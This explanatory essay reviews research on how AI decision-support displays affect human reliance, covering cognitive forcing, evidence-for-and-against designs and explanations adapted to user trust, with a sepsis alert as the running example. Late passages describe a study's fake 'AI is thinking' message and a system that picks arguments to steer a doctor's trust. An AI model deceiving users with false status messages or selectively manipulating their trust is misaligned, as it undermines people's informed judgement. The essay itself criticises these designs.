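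The weights did contain the information needed to catch the mistake. The researchers used the $350,000 figure to choose apartments that the model would overprice. They had time to study the model and knew what they were looking for, while participants had to price one apartment after another. A hospital's safety team could likewise benefit from seeing a model's weights, even if the same weights would only distract a doctor during an alert.

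### Whether people read explanations

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, compared explanation formats and found that participants often barely looked at them. Their analysis covers 283 people who predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw no explanation, and others saw feature contributions as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

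In a later round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the answer that was plainly wrong. Of those who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. Across the study, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 45% of cases.

The fast decisions were no worse than the slow ones, though the researchers had first suspected carelessness. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on hard cases. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI had confirmed everyone's first choice. Participants generally spent about half as long on advice that agreed with them.

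Users can sensibly save time by skipping explanations that support their own view, but when a user and the system make the same mistake, the user has little reason to read the explanation that could expose it.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's own. Text was especially persuasive for people without experience of AI. They switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. People with experience switched 51% of the time when it was right and 37% when it was wrong.

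The comparison between formats is weak because Spillner and colleagues collected the data on text and bar charts in a later round, with a different model behind the advice. They also describe their analysis as exploratory. The finding that people look longer when the AI disagrees doesn't have this problem, since it held for every format.

### Four ways to arrange the information

When designers can't rely on users to read everything, they can change what users see first and what users have to do before seeing more.

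| Arrangement | What the doctor would see | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | The 18% risk and all the information behind it | She misses the item that matters |
| Details on request | The 18% risk, with buttons for the rest | She never presses the buttons |
| Own judgement first | The readings alone, then the 18% once she has recorded her view | It takes longer, and she may cling to her first view |
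| Evidence for and against | Findings that support or contradict sepsis, dehydration and heart failure, with no recommendation | She skips the evidence or weighs it badly |

Showing everything at once takes the least effort to use, but it did badly in the two experiments that tested it most directly, the apartment study and the cognitive forcing experiment described below.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, but they didn't test this. Hiding an explanation keeps it from distracting users from the case, but it won't help those who have no reason to ask for it or don't know it exists.

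A designer could deal with this by hiding only what users can safely miss. The model's weights can go behind a button, but a notice that nobody has measured the patient's lactate should be visible from the start, because a doctor who doesn't suspect the problem won't look for it.

**The user's own judgement first.** Asking users to decide before they see the advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick judgements to make people think harder. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions: people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation only after making their own decision, pressing a button, or waiting 30 seconds.

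The 199 online participants in the analysis looked at photographs of meals. They had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The researchers compared cognitive forcing with no AI and with two ordinary displays that showed the suggestion and explanation at once.

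| | No AI | Ordinary displays | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong** | | | |
| Found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| **All cases** | | | |
| Found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy didn't improve, so a loss on right suggestions must have roughly offset the gain on wrong ones. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary displays and about 67% with cognitive forcing. That trade-off could still be worthwhile if the AI's mistakes are especially dangerous.

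The three versions didn't differ significantly from each other, so it's unclear whether people need to commit to an answer or whether any interruption would be enough.

According to the paper's summary, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The average ratings differed less than this suggests. Participants rated cognitive forcing as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5), but their trust in the system and their wish to use it frequently were not significantly lower. However, participants who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose the most popular display could easily choose the wrong one.

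Cognitive forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort chose the best overall replacement 11% of the time with it, up from 2%. For those who enjoy mental effort less, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups became better at finding the right ingredient.

Committing to an answer can make people reluctant to change it. In the study of university students, participants were less likely to switch the longer they had spent on their first choice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing the AI's advice made less use of it, even though the AI was more accurate. The dermatology experiments on written rationales suggested the opposite danger, that people defer more when they see the AI's answer first, but the difference wasn't statistically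 significant.

**Evidence for and against several options.** All of these arrangements end with a recommendation. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which usually doesn't give one. The system may rule out unlikely options, but the user chooses which of the others to examine and sees the evidence for and against each. In one example, a skin lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support a diagnosis of one kind of skin cancer, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against that diagnosis.

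Miller argues that this is closer to how good decision-makers work. In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. Trainees who formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it did best. An ordinary explanation does little to help people work this way, because it mostly supports the system's own answer.

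Le and colleagues built a version using the "weight of evidence". For an input *x* and a possible answer *h*, this is

log [*P*(*x* if *h* is true) / *P*(*x* if *h* is false)].

A positive weight supports the answer and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose a lactate of about 3 is six times as common in patients who will develop sepsis as in others, and a normal temperature is half as common. With natural logarithms, the lactate has a weight of +1.79 and the temperature has a weight of −0.69. The weights add up to 1.10, so the two findings together triple the odds of sepsis. On a ward where 4% of patients develop sepsis, the risk for a patient with both findings would be 11%.

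Adding weights this way assumes the inputs are independent, as Le and colleagues assumed in their model. When inputs are correlated, such as heart rate and lactate, adding the weights partly counts the same evidence twice.

In one set of experiments, participants used six facts about a house to judge whether its price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence about all three price levels, also without the prediction. The third group made more accurate judgements than the other two. It over-relied on the AI less than the group that saw the prediction, but under-relied slightly more.

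Anyone who added up the evidence could still work out the hidden recommendation. The three price levels were equally common in the data, so the level with the highest total weight was the model's prediction. The display may have helped because it made people look at the alternatives while they worked this out.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such improvement. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the chance that the person earned more than the median income. One group had no AI. The others saw a recommendation alone, evidence alone, both together, or evidence that appeared only when they pressed a button. The last group, which represented Miller's proposal, did not make significantly better decisions, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence, even though accurate estimates could earn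 them up to £6.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start, while Kornowicz showed none until people asked, so the disappointing result may reflect the effect of giving details on request more than the effect of presenting evidence for and against. Four cases per person also give a noisy measure of performance. Neither study tested professionals. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that presents evidence for and against skin cancer diagnoses, but only as a demonstration, and *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) still describes the approach as a long-term research programme.

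Miller expects decision support that helps people test their own ideas to demand more effort than recommendations and to be less popular. But when he presented the choice to an audience as one between two friends, only three of more than 100 people preferred the friend who always gives an answer to the one who helps them test their own ideas. People may feel differently when they are tired, such as at the end of a night shift.

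### Adapting the display to the case and the user

A display can show more when a case needs it. The warning about unusual apartments worked this way, and a hospital could similarly flag a patient whose readings are rare in the training data. Such a warning would miss errors that look ordinary, like the false zeros at the child-welfare hotline.

A system could also adapt to how much the user trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing fictitious patients. Each participant decided 30 cases. They first answered each case alone, then saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

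Doctors' trust in the AI affected how they responded to its next diagnosis. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers therefore added supporting explanations (short arguments for the AI's answer) when trust was below 5, and counter-explanations (reasons the answer might be wrong) when trust was above 8. Supporting explanations reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13–31% across the tasks, and counter-explanations reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10–23%. Final accuracy at those moments also improved. Showing supporting explanations every time worked less well and made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate.

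In a further test with a real language model and lay participants, adapting the explanations produced similar results:

| | No adaptation | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These figures need some caution because they cover only cases in which the participant and the AI initially disagreed. The researchers also compared moments when people in each group reported low or high trust. Explanations can themselves change trust, so those moments may have differed between the groups. In the main experiments, people who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and some of the benefit could have come from the extra time. A forced ten-second pause without any explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high.

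The method would be hard to use in a hospital because doctors won't rate their trust after every alert, and they often don't learn for days whether an alert was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the history of each session instead. Their best methods scored only 0.5 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many moments of low or high trust a method detects with how often those detections are correct.

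### The objection that this steers the user

A system that measures trust and then chooses which arguments to show is designed to change what the user does. Suppose a doctor distrusts the sepsis system because it missed two patients last week. If the system responds by showing her only arguments in its favour, it treats her reasonable distrust as a problem to correct and omits the opposing arguments she is looking for.

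Srinivasan and Thomason reply that the aim is to recognize when trust interferes with careful thought, not to make users behave in a certain way. They oppose misrepresenting the AI's beliefs and recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust. They also accept that high trust may be fine when the AI is much more accurate than the user, so a better system would compare trust with actual performance.

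The experiment with an overconfident AI provides some support for this reply. The AI was right 64% of the time, while participants alone answered 67% of the science questions correctly, so low trust was often justified. Supporting explanations still made participants' decisions more accurate when their trust was low, which suggests they could judge the arguments to some extent instead of simply giving in to them.

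The reply is less convincing for another part of the study, in which, when trust was low, some participants saw a message that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message didn't help, and even if it had, it would have been deceptive in a hospital. Pausing is easier to defend when the system shows the real reason, such as "Please check the lactate before you continue."

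Disclosure doesn't fully answer the objection either, because a doctor who knows that the system selects arguments still can't see what it left out. A safer design would keep the evidence on both sides available to everyone and adapt only what appears first. It could also respond to facts about the case that the doctor can verify, such as a missing reading, instead of to an estimate of her state of mind.

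### Expertise, urgency and alert volume

Most of these experiments tested lay people on low-stakes tasks. Miller warns that experts may respond differently, since their quick judgements draw on long experience, and cites a study in which intuition did better than step-by-step reasoning in diagnosing stomach and bowel disorders. An experienced doctor may therefore gain little from a forced pause. A trainee might gain more from answering first, but might also lack a good first answer to protect.

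Urgency limits how much a user can explore. Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent, important decisions in which people have time to compare options, and accepts that recommendations may still be best for decisions made in large numbers. A teacher who places pupils in courses once a year could work through the evidence for each course, while a doctor with a deteriorating patient may have time for only one fact and one action.

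An alert also makes it difficult to ask for the user's judgement first, because the interruption reveals that the system has flagged the patient as at risk. A hotline worker, however, could record their own judgement of the call before the score appears. In a hospital, doctors could record how concerned they are about each patient during the morning round, and the screen could show that assessment beside any later alert. The assessment would be out of date if the patient's condition had changed.

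Small delays add up when the same person receives a lot of advice. A 30-second wait each time adds two minutes to the shift of a doctor who gets four alerts, but it would add 50 minutes to the day of a radiologist who reads 100 X-rays. Time spent checking advice adds up too. Suppose a prescribing system gives wrong advice in 5% of cases, and a two-minute check catches 60% of its mistakes. A doctor who checks every case spends about 67 minutes for each mistake she catches. If the software can pick out a group of cases in which 25% of the advice is wrong, and she checks only those, she spends about 13 minutes per mistake caught.

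The hospital would still need to check some of the other cases at random, since the software may not flag mistakes it doesn't recognize. A pharmacist or safety team could do this after the shift, when nobody is waiting for a prescription.
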